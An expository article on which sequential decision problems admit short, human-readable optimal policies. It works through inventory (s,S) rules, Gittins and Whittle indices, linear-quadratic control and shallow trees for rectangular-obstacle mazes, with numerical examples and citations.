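# Which sequential decision problems have policies that people can read and check

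## Decision problems, policies and what makes a policy readable

In a sequential decision problem, someone has to act repeatedly, and each action affects what comes next. Examples include a shopkeeper reordering stock every week and a doctor adjusting a drug at each visit. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every situation that can arise. Computers have become good at finding policies that score well, mainly by training neural networks. But as Topin, Milani and colleagues (2021) point out in *Iterative Bounding MDPs*, such a network encodes its policy in thousands to millions of interacting numbers, which makes it difficult to inspect directly. A policy is interpretable when its form and size let a person read it, follow it by hand and check it.

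Ventilator triage shows why people want readable policies. When ventilators run short, hospital staff must decide under stress who gets one, and the public may dispute their decisions. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Resource Allocation with Application to Ventilator Triage* (Grand-Clément, Goyal and colleagues, 2021) reports that 26 US states have guidelines for rationing scarce medical resources, often simple enough to draw as a small tree of yes-or-no questions. Experts wrote these guidelines from judgment, and nobody knew how well they worked. The paper derives a new tree-shaped rule from the records of 807 COVID-19 patients and estimates, by simulation, that it could cut excess deaths by up to 25% compared with New York State's official rule. Both rules are readable, so the estimate doesn't show how much better an unreadable rule could have done.

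### States, actions and returns

The standard model of a sequential decision problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

*Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes* (Kohler, Akrour and Preux, 2026) uses a small example in which four cells form a square, with coordinates x and y running from 0 to 2. The agent moves up, down, left or right, and stays in the bottom-right cell, the goal, once it gets there. Every action has a reward of 0 except those taken in the goal cell, which we assume have a reward of 1 each.

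The return is the sum of the rewards, with later ones discounted:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the goal cell has value 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, a cell next to it has value 9, and the far corner has value 8.1. If outcomes are random, each value is an average over the possible outcomes.

An optimal policy has the highest expected return. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, separates two versions of this idea. A policy may be optimal for one particular distribution of starting states, or it may be uniformly optimal, meaning best for all starting distributions at the same time. Uniform optimality sounds like a lot to ask, but every MDP with finitely many states and actions and γ below 1 has a deterministic policy that achieves it. Such a policy looks only at the current state and always takes the same action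 there. RL Theory's *The Fundamental Theorem*, a chapter of lecture notes, gives the proof. Let v\*(s) be the highest return that any policy can get from state s, including policies that remember the past or roll dice. These values satisfy

v\*(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v\*(s′) ]

where the sum runs over next states s′. A policy that takes a maximising action in each state then earns v\*(s) from every s.

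So an optimal policy needs neither memory nor randomness, which removes two obstacles to reading it. Randomising leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, and Grand-Clément wonders how one would explain that to medical practitioners. The remaining obstacle is length, because the theorem provides a table with one row per state. That means four rows for the grid, but about 1.1 trillion for a problem with 40 yes-or-no variables. The theorem does not establish whether the table has a short description.

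The grid has more than one optimal policy. In the top-left cell, going right and going down are equally good because both neighbours are worth 9, and in the goal cell all actions are equally good. If the policy goes right in the top-left cell and down in the goal cell, the table shrinks to one test: if x ≤ 1 go right, otherwise go down. If it goes down in both, the tree needs a second test, on y, for the same return. Finding a readable policy therefore means searching among all the optimal ones instead of taking whichever one a solver prints.

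### The forms a readable policy can take

Take a driver following another car, with speed in metres per second and the gap in metres. The forms that recur in the literature look like this:

| Form | How it picks an action | Specimen |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold rule | One quantity against a cut-off | Brake if gap < 20 |
| Linear rule | A weighted sum of variables, or the largest of several | Brake if 2 × speed − gap > 0 |
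| Decision tree | Successive yes-or-no tests on single variables | If gap < 20, brake; otherwise, if speed < 25, accelerate; otherwise coast |
| Oblique tree | Successive tests on weighted sums | If 2 × speed − gap > 0, brake; otherwise, if speed < 25, accelerate; otherwise coast |
| Short program | Arithmetic, loops and conditions | For each car ahead that is getting closer, divide its gap by the closing speed; brake if any result is below 3 |

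Linear rules from actual research are less friendly. In MountainCar, a standard test problem, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, print a complete linear policy for it. From the position p and the velocity v the policy computes three scores, and the car takes the action with the highest:

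- push left: 0.969p − 30.830v + 0.575
- coast: −0.205p + 22.592v − 0.630
- push right: −0.763p + 8.237v + 0.054

Near the valley floor, at p = −0.5, a car rolling right at v = 0.02 gets scores of −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so it pushes right. A car rolling left at the same speed gets 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. Around there, the nine numbers amount to "push the way you are already moving", but a reader has to calculate the scores to find that out.

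### Following one decision and reading the whole policy

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, gave the most widely used account of what readers need. He calls a model simulatable if a person can contemplate all of it at once, and suggests testing whether the person can work through every calculation behind an output in reasonable time. He notes that this covers both the work needed for a single output and the total size of the model. Lipton was writing mainly about models that make predictions. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues apply the same distinction to policies, separating how hard it is to work out the action in a given state from how hard it is to read the whole policy. They replace the human reader with machine measurements of time and size.

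Following one decision of a linear rule takes about as much reading as checking the whole rule, because every decision uses every number. For a tree, checking the whole policy can take much more reading than following one decision. A full binary tree of depth 20 reaches an action after 20 tests but contains 1,048,575 tests, which would take about twelve days to read at one per second without a break. A nurse could use such a tree for one patient, but a committee could not find out by reading it whether it ever withholds treatment from some group of patients.

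This is why Lipton denies that trees or linear models are interpretable by nature, and why he thinks a compact neural network may be more transparent than a deep tree. He grants that "reasonable" time is subjective, though human limits narrow the range of plausible answers. The usual remedy is to cap the depth, as *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) does for its standard decision trees. A cap of d limits each decision to at most d tests and the whole tree to at most 2ᵈ − 1. The whole tree can therefore have up to 15 tests at depth 4, few enough to fit on an index card, and up to 1,023 at depth 10.

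### Everything depends on the vocabulary

The linear rule in the table, brake if 2 × speed − gap > 0, is the driving-school advice to stay two seconds behind the car in front. If the policy can also use the time gap (gap divided by speed), the rule becomes a single test, brake if the time gap is below 2. A tree that can only test speed and gap separately has to approximate the rule in steps. For speeds up to 30, in bands of 5, it needs five tests to find the band and six more for the gaps. Even with these 11 tests, if each cut-off errs on the safe side, the car may brake up to 10 metres too early.

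These versions share the same driving problem and differ only in vocabulary, the set of features and operations the policy may use. So a statement such as "this problem has a three-test policy" is incomplete unless we also specify which tests are available.

It is also easy to make a policy look simple by moving its complexity into its features. If a feature called "danger" equals 1 in exactly those states where the optimal action is to brake, the policy is a single test, and all the complexity is in the feature's definition. Lipton rules this out with a separate requirement, decomposability, which says that each input, parameter and calculation should have an intuitive meaning of its own. "Diastolic blood pressure over 150" meets this requirement, but heavily engineered or anonymous features don't, however short the model built on them. Topin and colleagues likewise count trees as decomposable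 only if their inputs are interpretable. There is no agreed way to weigh a longer policy against a more elaborate feature, which makes it harder to compare policies that use different features.

People sometimes object to a feature for reasons other than length or clarity. Age strongly predicts how a COVID-19 patient will fare and is easy to read off a chart, but Grand-Clément and colleagues report that ethicists disagree about whether a triage rule should use it.

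### What a restriction on form does

A policy that has to be short will take the same action in some states where different actions would be better. In a decision tree, all the states that end at the same leaf get the same action. The smallest example has one-step episodes and two states, A and B, that the policy cannot distinguish. In A, "left" gives a reward of 1 and "right" gives 0. In B, the rewards are reversed. A policy that distinguishes the states can get 1 every time. If 70% of episodes start in A, a policy that must take the same action in both states gets at best 0.7 on average, by always choosing "left". If 70% start in B, the best single action is "right".

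The loss here, 0.3, is the price of interpretability, defined as the best return of any policy minus the best return of a policy in the permitted form, size and vocabulary. It can be zero, as in the four-cell grid, but not negative, because no policy can beat the true optimum. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues report that more interpretable policies sometimes perform better. This is consistent with the definition, because a small policy can beat a trained network that isn't optimal. For trees, *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) shows how to calculate the best return of a permitted policy, by maximising the discounted return directly over trees of limited size.

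The example also shows that restricted policies are not guaranteed to include one that is best from every state. Going left in A and right in B is optimal whatever the starting odds, but the best restricted policy depends on those odds, so someone has to decide how the starting states should count. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Hauskrecht, 2011) lists the options in a closely related setting, where the agent sees its state only in part. A policy can be judged by its worst start, by an average over starts, or by one given start, which is the most common choice. In the two-state case, judging by the worst start makes tossing a coin, which scores 0.5, better than either fixed action, which scores 0.

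The damage grows when steps are repeated. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives an example with two states that look the same to the policy. In each state, one action gives a reward of R and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action gives −R and leaves the agent in place. The rewarded action is different in each state. An agent that always takes the same action therefore receives R at most once, then −R at every later step. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, its return is at best −8, while an agent that could tell the states apart would get 10. Choosing between the actions by coin toss gives an average return of 0. Alternating between them, which requires remembering the previous action, gives at least 8. Increasing R makes the loss from confusing these two states arbitrarily large.

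Grand-Clément and colleagues prove something similar for trees: the best tree policy may depend on the starting condition and even on the history. They also prove that when tree policies can use the history, the best one never needs to choose actions at random. The policy in the two-state example had no memory, so tossing a coin helped, though less than memory would have.

### Existence, search and checking

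Asking whether a problem has a readable policy can mean asking whether a policy with near-optimal return exists in the permitted form, whether an algorithm can find it, or whether someone can check that it behaves as it should. A yes to one of these questions does not answer the other two.

Finding the best readable policy is harder in the worst case than finding the best policy of any kind, even though there are far fewer readable policies. Without a restriction, standard methods compute an optimal policy in time polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions and 1/(1 − γ), as RL Theory explains, because they can improve the action in each state separately. A tree groups many states into one leaf, so changing the leaf's action to help some of them may hurt others. Grand-Clément and colleagues show that computing an optimal tree policy includes computing an optimal classification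 tree as a special case. That problem is known to be NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. The popular alternative is distillation, which trains a large network first and then trains a small tree to copy its actions. However, Kohler, Akrour and Preux note that the tree that best imitates the network may differ substantially from the best tree for the task, and Topin and colleagues warn that the copy can be arbitrarily worse than the original.

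Reading a policy and checking it are different tasks. Each path through a decision tree is a list of inequalities followed by an action, so a computer can sometimes prove a property of a tree that is too large for a person to read. A person can also understand a one-line policy at a glance and still not know where it leads after a thousand steps, because that depends as much on the transitions as on the policy.

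## Stock control, bandits and linear control, where the best policy is provably simple

Every finite MDP has an optimal policy that can be written as a table, but for a few classical problems mathematicians have proved that an optimal policy fits on one line, however many states there are. Three of these are ordering stock, choosing among competing projects, and steering a system that responds linearly. In each, the short policy depends on a particular feature of the transitions and costs, which a small change to the problem can remove.

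### Ordering stock with two numbers

At the end of each day, a shop counts its remaining units, x, and decides how many to order. The order arrives before the shop opens again. Demand is random and independent from day to day. Customers who find the shelf empty wait for the next delivery, so x can be negative. The shop pays a fixed fee K per order, a price per unit, and a daily cost for every leftover unit and every waiting customer.

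Scarf proved in 1960 that the best policy for this kind of stock control problem needs only two numbers, s and S. *On the stochastic inventory problem under order capacity constraints* (2023) restates his rule, which is to order S − x units if the current stock level x is below s, and otherwise to order nothing.

*Optimality Conditions for Inventory Control* (Feinberg, 2016) gives formulas for s and S. Let G(y) be the expected cost of starting with y units, including the purchase price of all y units and all later costs. S is the stock level at which G is lowest. With x units in stock, ordering up to S lowers the expected cost when G(x) is greater than K + G(S), and s is the lowest stock level at which it doesn't.

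Suppose the shop will open for only one more day. Demand is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 9, a unit costs 2, a leftover unit costs 1, a waiting customer costs 7 and the order fee is 5. Then G looks like this:

| Units at opening, y | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, G(y) | 31.5 | 27.3 | 23.9 | 21.3 | 19.5 | 18.5 | 18.3 | 18.9 |

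The lowest cost is at 6, so S = 6, and ordering up to 6 costs 5 + 18.3 = 23.3. Doing nothing costs 23.9 with 2 units left and 21.3 with 3 left, so the shop should order at 2 but not at 3. The whole policy is "if fewer than 3 are left, order up to 6". Without the order fee, s would equal S and the shop would top up to 6 every evening, which is called a base-stock policy.

With more days to go, G also contains future costs, and this is where the proof gets difficult. The costs in the table are convex, meaning that they form a single bowl, so the shop orders in one unbroken range of low stock levels. But the fixed fee puts bumps in the future costs. If the bumps were large enough, the best policy might be to order at 2 units, not at 4, and again at 6. Scarf's solution was a weaker property, K-convexity, which limits the size of the bumps. For any x < y and any λ between 0 and 1, it requires

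G((1 − λ)x + λy) ≤ (1 − λ)G(x) + λG(y) + λK.

Without the last term, this is ordinary convexity. To see why the weaker version is enough, suppose the shop should not order at some level x₁ below S, so G(x₁) ≤ K + G(S). Any level x₂ between x₁ and S is a weighted average of the two, so setting y = S in the inequality bounds G(x₂) by a weighted average of G(x₁) and K + G(S), which is at most K + G(S). The shop should therefore not order at x₂ either, so there can't be a second ordering range between x₁ and S. A similar argument rules out ordering above S. The rest of the proof shows that if G is K-convex with n days to go, it is also K-convex with n + 1.

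Feinberg lists conditions under which the (s, S) rule may not be optimal. One is a limit on how much the shop can order at a time. Another is a low cost of making customers wait, combined with heavy discounting. If a unit costs 2 and a waiting customer costs 1 per day, leaving that customer waiting forever has a discounted cost of 1/(1 − γ), which is less than the cost of the unit when γ is below 0.5.

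### Policies that move in one direction

Under an (s, S) rule, the order never gets larger as stock rises. A policy is called monotone if its action moves in only one direction as the state rises. *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (2015) credits Topkis with the standard way to prove that a policy is monotone, which uses a condition called supermodularity.

Let Q(x, a) be the return from taking action a in state x and acting optimally afterwards. Q is supermodular if the advantage of a higher action over a lower one never shrinks as x rises. Once the higher action is better, it stays better in all higher states. For example, a machine's condition might run from 1 (nearly broken) to 100 (new), with "replace" as the lower action and "keep running" as the higher one. The advantage of keeping the machine grows with its condition, so an optimal policy is to replace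 it below some cut-off. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to assign the two actions to 100 conditions, but only 101 of them have this form. Rules that intensify treatment as a patient's risk rises have the same form.

Nobody knows Q in advance, so the useful conditions are on the MDP itself. *Interval Dominance based Structural Results for Markov Decision Process* (2022) gives the textbook conditions. A higher state must bring higher rewards and tend to lead to higher states. The advantage of the higher action, both in immediate reward and in the chance of reaching high states, must also grow with the state. The paper calls this last requirement, known as supermodularity, restrictive and proves the same conclusion under weaker conditions. *Computing monotone policies for Markov decision processes* (2017) mentions stock control, queues, pricing and equipment replacement as areas where monotone policies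 occur.

With a single state variable, a monotone policy needs at most one cut-off between each pair of neighbouring actions. Monotonicity helps a reader less when the state has several variables, because with two variables of 100 levels each, the boundary between two actions can be a staircase with up to 100 steps.

### One number for each project

In a bandit problem, an agent has several projects and works on one at a time. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2023) describes the standard version, in which each project has its own state, the chosen project yields a reward and changes state at random, and the others keep their current states. Ten projects with ten states each have 10 billion joint states, so a table of optimal actions would have 10 billion rows.

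Gittins and Jones showed that 100 numbers, one index for each project state, are enough to specify an optimal policy. Each index depends only on that project's own rewards and transitions, and the policy is to always work on the project with the highest index. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) describes the index as the highest price worth paying for the chance to keep playing. It equals the best discounted average reward that the project can offer if the agent may stop at any time.

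For example, suppose a project yields a reward of 0 the first time, 10 the second time and nothing afterwards. With γ = 0.9, stopping after two plays gives an average of (0 + 9)/(1 + 0.9) = 4.74. The agent should therefore start this project before one that always yields 4, but not before one that always yields 5.

Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, show that the index can rank options differently from their immediate expected gain. An agent has a prize of 10 available and can pay 1 per box to open either or both of two closed boxes before taking a single prize. Box 1 contains 14 with probability 1/2 and otherwise nothing. Box 2 contains 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing. Opening only box 1 raises the expected result by 1, and opening only box 2 raises it by 0.6, so immediate gain ranks box 1 first. A box's index is the available prize g at which the expected gain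 from opening the box equals the cost of opening it. For box 1, solving ½(14 − g) = 1 gives g = 12, and for box 2, solving ⅕(18 − g) = 1 gives g = 13. The agent should therefore open box 2 first, which gives an expected result of 11.4, compared with 11.3 when starting with box 1.

The best policy can use an index calculated separately for each project. *Relaxed Indexability and Index Policy for Partially Observable Restless Bandits* (2021) lists four classical proofs of this, and Weber's, which is based on fair charges, needs no equations. In his argument, a casino charges a fee for each play of a project. It sets the fee at the project's index, the highest price at which a player can still break even. If the index later falls below the fee, the casino lowers the fee to match, but it never raises it. No policy can therefore earn more on average than it pays in fees.

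A project's fees never rise, so paying the highest available fee first maximizes the discounted total. If two projects have fees 5, 3, 1 and 4, 2, the index policy pays them in the order 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. It also breaks even, because it never leaves a project whose index is still above its fee. Its reward therefore equals the highest discounted total of fees that any policy could pay, so no policy can do better.

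This argument works only if each project's sequence of fees is the same regardless of what happens elsewhere and how long the project waits. Independent projects that freeze while idle meet this condition. *The Gittins index is optimal for dynamic allocation with conditionally independent filtrations* (Wang, 2023) shows that a form of conditional independence is enough. But if opening one box reveals something about what is in another, a number computed from one box alone leaves out relevant information. Scully and Terenin note that the index may still be a good guide in that case, but is no longer guaranteed to be optimal.

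The independence also makes the policy easier to check. In a clinical trial with several treatments, the state of each treatment is its record of successes and failures. As *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) points out, a single table of indices works for any number of treatments. A doctor can look up and compare the indices by hand, but working out why an index has its value requires solving a stopping problem.

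### Linear systems with quadratic cost

The third problem is to keep a system near a target. The state x is the distance from the target, and the control u pushes the system. In the simplest case, the next state is x + u, and each step adds a penalty of x² + u², which grows with both the distance from the target and the size of the push. Future penalties are not discounted.

Suppose that the lowest total cost from x has the form Px² for some number P. It must then satisfy

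Px² = min over u of [ x² + u² + P(x + u)² ].

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives 2u + 2P(x + u) = 0, so u = −Px/(1 + P). Substituting this into the equation gives P = 1 + P/(1 + P), which simplifies to P² − P − 1 = 0. The positive solution is P = 1.618, the golden ratio, and the optimal policy is u = −0.618x. If x starts at 10, the first control is u = −6.18, which moves x to 3.82. The next step moves x to 1.46, and x keeps shrinking toward zero, for a total cost of 161.8.

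The same calculation works with many state variables and controls. If the next state is Ax + Bu and the cost is xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where capital letters stand for matrices, P solves the Riccati equation

P = Q + AᵀPA − AᵀPB(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA

and the optimal policy is u = −(R + BᵀPB)⁻¹BᵀPA x. Engineers call this the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). *Separable Approximations of Optimal Value Functions and Their Representation by Neural Networks* (2025) gives the usual conditions for a unique stabilising solution, in the continuous-time version. Roughly, the control must be able to stabilise the system, and the cost must register any instability.

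The best policy is linear because of two properties of quadratic functions. A quadratic function stays quadratic after a linear change of state, the addition of another quadratic, and minimisation over the control u. The u that minimises such a quadratic is a linear function of the state x. Linear policies can also work for simulated robots, but this argument does not apply to those robots.

With 12 state variables and 4 controls, the LQR policy is still a one-line formula, but it has 48 coefficients, and each control depends on all 12 state variables.

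### When unserved customers leave

When orders take several days to arrive and customers are willing to wait, the base-stock rule is still optimal if the shop counts stock on order as well as stock on the shelf. *Optimality gap of constant-order policies decays exponentially in the lead time* (2014) describes this result and notes that it fails if customers who find the shelf empty go elsewhere. The total is then not enough information, because ten units due tomorrow may save sales that ten units due next week cannot. *Projected Inventory Level Policies for Lost Sales Inventory Systems* (2021) states that the optimal order depends on each outstanding order. With ten outstanding orders of 0 to 20 units each, the policy has to cover about 16.7 trillion combinations.

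*Asymptotic Optimality of Constant-Order Policies for Lost Sales Inventory Models* (2012) proves that an even simpler rule, ordering the same amount every period regardless of stock, becomes optimal as the delivery delay grows. When the delay is long, so much random demand occurs before an order arrives that today's stock barely helps predict what the shop will need. The 2012 bounds guaranteed a small loss relative to the best policy only for very long delays, but the 2014 paper shows that this loss shrinks exponentially with the delay.

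Base-stock rules, by contrast, become optimal as the penalty for a lost sale grows. *Projected Inventory Level Policies for Lost Sales Inventory Systems* analyses a rule with a single parameter, which is to order enough to bring the expected stock at the time of delivery up to a fixed level. This rule becomes optimal both as delivery delays grow and as the penalty grows. It fits on one line and uses a quantity that a shopkeeper would understand, but that quantity has to be calculated from all the outstanding orders. These results don't establish how well the rule does at moderate delays and penalties, where a shop may have to operate.

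### When idle projects keep changing

Whittle studied restless bandits, in which projects can change state while nobody works on them. For example, patients relapse between visits, and machines wear out between inspections. The fair-charge argument fails for these bandits because a project's fees depend on how long it has waited.

Niño-Mora cites a proof by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis that finding an optimal policy for restless bandits is PSPACE-hard, even when every project changes state in a fully predictable way. A PSPACE-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input. Researchers regard PSPACE-hardness as stronger evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness.

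Whittle proposed a way to assign one number to each project even when projects change while idle. If the agent must work on M of the N projects at each step, he relaxed this to M projects on average. Each project can then be treated separately, with a subsidy for leaving it idle. The Whittle index of a state is the subsidy at which working and resting are equally good. It is properly defined only if raising the subsidy never makes working best in a state where resting was best, a property called indexability. For projects that do not change while idle, it reduces to the Gittins index.

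Suppose a van collects goods from several identical sites. A site yields 4 if the van last visited one day ago, 6 after two days, and 7 after three or more. The owner wants the highest average return per day and receives a subsidy λ for each day a site goes unvisited. Visiting a site every day earns an average of 4, and visiting every second day earns (6 + λ)/2, so the two are equal when λ = 2. Visits every two and every three days are equally good when λ = 4, and visits every three and every four days when λ = 7. The indices for waits of one, two, and three or more days are therefore 2, 4 and 7, so the van should go to the sites that have waited longest. If the sites differ, the ranking is less obvious but just as easy to follow.

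Whittle's index is generally not optimal. Whittle conjectured that its loss per project would vanish as N and M grow in a fixed ratio. Niño-Mora reports that Weber and Weiss showed this is false in general but true under a condition on the system's large-scale behaviour, which is typically hard to check. *Restless Bandits with Average Reward* (Hong, Xie and colleagues, 2023) avoids that condition and obtains a loss of order 1/√N, so quadrupling the number of projects halves the bound. Its method simulates an ideal version of each project and steers the real projects towards the simulated ones. *Achieving Exponential Asymptotic Optimality in Average-Reward Restless Bandits without Global Attractor Assumption* (2024) obtains a loss that shrinks exponentially with N under weaker assumptions than earlier work, but only for identical projects. The policies with these guarantees are somewhat harder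 to read, because a person can rank projects by hand far more easily than track a simulation of each one.

### When the control has a limit

Real motors and valves have maximum settings. In the scalar example, suppose u can be at most 1 in either direction. The best policy is then the old one, clipped at this limit. It uses u = −0.618x when |x| is at most 1.618, and otherwise pushes towards zero with full force. Let V(x) be the lowest possible cost starting from x with the limit in place. At x = 1.618, the unconstrained policy also uses full force, so the cost of pushing slightly harder equals the reduction in future cost. Because V is convex, that reduction grows as x increases, so full force remains best for larger x.

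A strictly linear policy does noticeably worse. It can be no steeper than u = −0.2x if it is to respect the limit from every start between −5 and 5, and its cost from x = 5 is then 72.2, compared with 59.6 for the clipped rule. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) also finds that a clipped rule beats linear ones. It proves this for a scalar system and illustrates it by simulation for a two-variable system. In the simulation, the linear rule is the best one found by a dense search, but it is not proven optimal.

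Clipping isn't optimal in general when there are more variables. *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems* (Bemporad, Morari and colleagues, 2002) shows that the exact policy is still continuous and piecewise linear. It divides the state space into regions with flat boundaries, with a linear formula for each region, so it is close to an oblique tree with a formula at each leaf. *Explicit solution of model predictive control via multiparametric quadratic programming* (Bemporad, 2000) presents the approach as a way to reduce computation by replacing an optimisation at every step with a simple function evaluation.

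How readable such a policy is depends on the number of regions. Each region corresponds to a set of limits that the optimal plan reaches. *On the structure of the set of active sets* (2018) notes that q limits give 2^q candidate sets. One control with an upper and a lower limit over ten steps has 20 limits and 1,048,576 candidates. The control can't be at both limits at once, which leaves 59,049, and many of these may never occur. Still, *Neural Compression of Long ADMM Trajectory for Multiparametric Quadratic Program* (2026) reports that the number of regions in an exact policy can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Even using the policy requires storing every region and finding the one that contains the current state, as *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Constrained Linear Systems* (2022) explains.

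An optimal policy can be simple even when the function that gives the lowest cost is complicated. In the clipped scalar example, this function, V, needs a new formula for each extra step of full force, so it has infinitely many pieces over the whole line, while the policy has three. In *On the Value Function of Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control of Piecewise Affine Systems*, Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026) construct a more extreme case with two state variables and costs that are absolute values instead of squares. The cost of pushing is so high that the optimal policy is never to push, yet V has infinitely many linear pieces within a bounded region.

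### Learning policies of a known form

Real shops also have promotions, seasons and uncertain deliveries, and no formula gives them an optimal policy. Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error, can help, and knowing the form of a good policy makes the training easier. In *DeepStock*, Xie, Hao and colleagues (2026) tried this on Tmall, an Alibaba online marketplace. Their neural network chooses a target stock level, and the order is the target minus everything in stock or on its way, or zero if that is negative. This is a base-stock rule whose target can differ between products and days.

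With the imposed form, DDPG, a standard learning method, needed 11 tuning attempts to beat a rival method in one set of synthetic tests, compared with 17 without it. PPO, another learning method, needed 7 instead of 32. On Alibaba's historical data, DDPG did best when it used the imposed form and its output was also scaled by past and forecast demand. With neither restriction, the share of days when products were out of stock was 10.1 percentage points higher, and stock sat for 6.1 days longer. The Alibaba figures come from only ten tuning attempts, so more tuning might have narrowed the gap.

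After a major rollout in April 2025, Xie and colleagues compared the actual results with a simulation of Alibaba's previous system. On average, international products sat in stock for one day less and domestic products for two days less, with no distinguishable change in how often products ran out. By October 2025, the method controlled more than a million combinations of product and warehouse.

Imposing the base-stock form clearly helped with training, but it makes only the last step of the policy interpretable. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the result as a policy with a form that operators can read, and an operator can see, for example, that the target is 500, that 320 units are in stock or on order, and that the system therefore orders 180. But a network sets the target, and Xie and colleagues mention networks with up to billions of parameters. The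 network also receives the stock level as an input, so in principle it can learn to undo the base-stock form entirely.

*Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (2025) finds that networks can also learn such structure without having it built in. Its policies showed many of the properties that theorists had derived for optimal policies, including monotonicity. People can test for these properties in a policy they cannot read, although finding a property in the tested states does not prove that it holds in every state.

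Learning an index policy gives a more readable result. Niño-Mora reviews several methods that learn Whittle indices when the transition probabilities are unknown. One of them, developed by Biswas and colleagues for public health, converges to the performance of the true indices. *Online Learning of Whittle Indices for Restless Bandits with Non-Stationary Transition Kernels* (2025) handles transition probabilities that change over time by learning from a sliding window of recent data. If each project has only a few states, the learned policy is a short table of numbers that a person can inspect and use by hand. Some of the methods Niño-Mora reviews store the indices in a neural network instead, so people can still follow the ranking but can't see where the numbers come from.

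## Mazes with rectangular obstacles, where a shallow optimal tree always exists

A robot that fetches goods in a warehouse has to get around the shelves to a loading bay in as few steps as possible. The floor may have millions of positions, but only the shelves make the route hard to choose. *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* (Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin, 2022) proves that every maze with k box-shaped obstacles in d dimensions has an optimal policy that is an oblique tree of depth O(log k + 2ᵈ), meaning at most a constant multiple of log k + 2ᵈ. On a flat floor, where d = 2, doubling the number of obstacles adds only about two tests to a decision. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the floor, which is infinite in the paper's model.

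In the two-dimensional version, the agent stands on a point with whole-number coordinates and moves one unit up, down, left or right. Each step carries a penalty of 1 until the agent reaches the goal. Obstacles are rectangles with sides parallel to the axes. The agent can walk along their edges, but if it tries to enter an obstacle, it stays where it is. Obstacles may overlap, so several can form an L or a U.

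### Reducing the floor to its corners

Suppose the goal is at (0, 0) and a single obstacle stretches from x = 3 to x = 6 and from y = −2 to y = 5. If we extend each side of the obstacle into a line across the whole floor and draw a vertical and a horizontal line through the goal, we get vertical lines at x = 0, 3 and 6 and horizontal lines at y = −2, 0 and 5. Mansour and colleagues call the nine points where these lines cross "corners".

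The central step of the proof is to show that, from any start, some shortest path goes to a corner of the agent's own rectangle and from then on travels only from corner to corner. Suppose a path comes in from the right, goes down at x = 2 and then continues left. Sliding the downward stretch to x = 3 shortens one horizontal part by 1 and lengthens the other by 1, so the path's length doesn't change. If the path turned back to the right after going down, the same slide would shorten both parts, so the path wasn't a shortest one. The stretch can't hit an obstacle as it slides, because every side of an obstacle lies on a line and there is no line between 2 and 3. Horizontal stretches slide the same way. After enough slides, everything except the opening moves lies on the lines.

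This sliding argument comes from *Shortest Path Queries in Rectilinear Worlds* (de Berg, van Kreveld and colleagues, 1991), which solved the same path problem so that computers could look up answers quickly. Mansour and colleagues reach the same conclusion by working back from the goal and rerouting each leg through a corner without lengthening the path.

What remains is a small network of corners, which Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for shortest paths, solves exactly. In the example, the distances to the goal are:

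| | x = 0 | x = 3 | x = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 5 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| y = 0 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| y = −2 | 2 | 5 | 8 |

An agent at (8, 2) is to the right of the obstacle, in a region with corners at (6, 0) and (6, 5). Going through (6, 0) takes 4 + 10 = 14 steps and going through (6, 5) takes 5 + 11 = 16, so the agent should pass below the obstacle. For any position in this region, the same comparison simplifies to one test of whether y ≤ 3. If it is, the agent should head for (6, 0), and otherwise for (6, 5).

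### Finding the agent's place among 40,000 rectangles

With 100 obstacles, each axis has up to 201 lines, two for each obstacle and one for the goal. These lines cross at up to 40,401 corners and divide the floor into about 40,000 rectangles. The tree finds the agent's rectangle by binary search, comparing x with the middle line, then with the middle line of the remaining half, until it has located x, and then doing the same for y. This takes at most eight comparisons per axis. Each comparison has three outcomes (less, equal or greater) because an agent on a line may be on the edge of an obstacle, and the tree must not treat it as inside the obstacle. With yes-or-no tests, the search takes up to nine per axis.

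The tree then needs at most three comparisons to pick the best of the rectangle's four corners. Inside a rectangle, the distance to the lower-left corner (x₁, y₁) is (x − x₁) + (y − y₁), and the other distances are similar sums, so every comparison is a linear test. Comparing diagonally opposite corners gives a test on x + y or x − y, so the tree is oblique.

A decision therefore takes at most 19 tests, and the agent needs to run them only once. The leaf it reaches gives an instruction such as "go left until x = 6", and each corner on the way has a stored next corner.

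The whole tree could contain up to 280,000 tests, because each of the 40,000 rectangles may need seven of its own to cover every outcome of the three comparisons. Reading them all at one per second would take more than three days.

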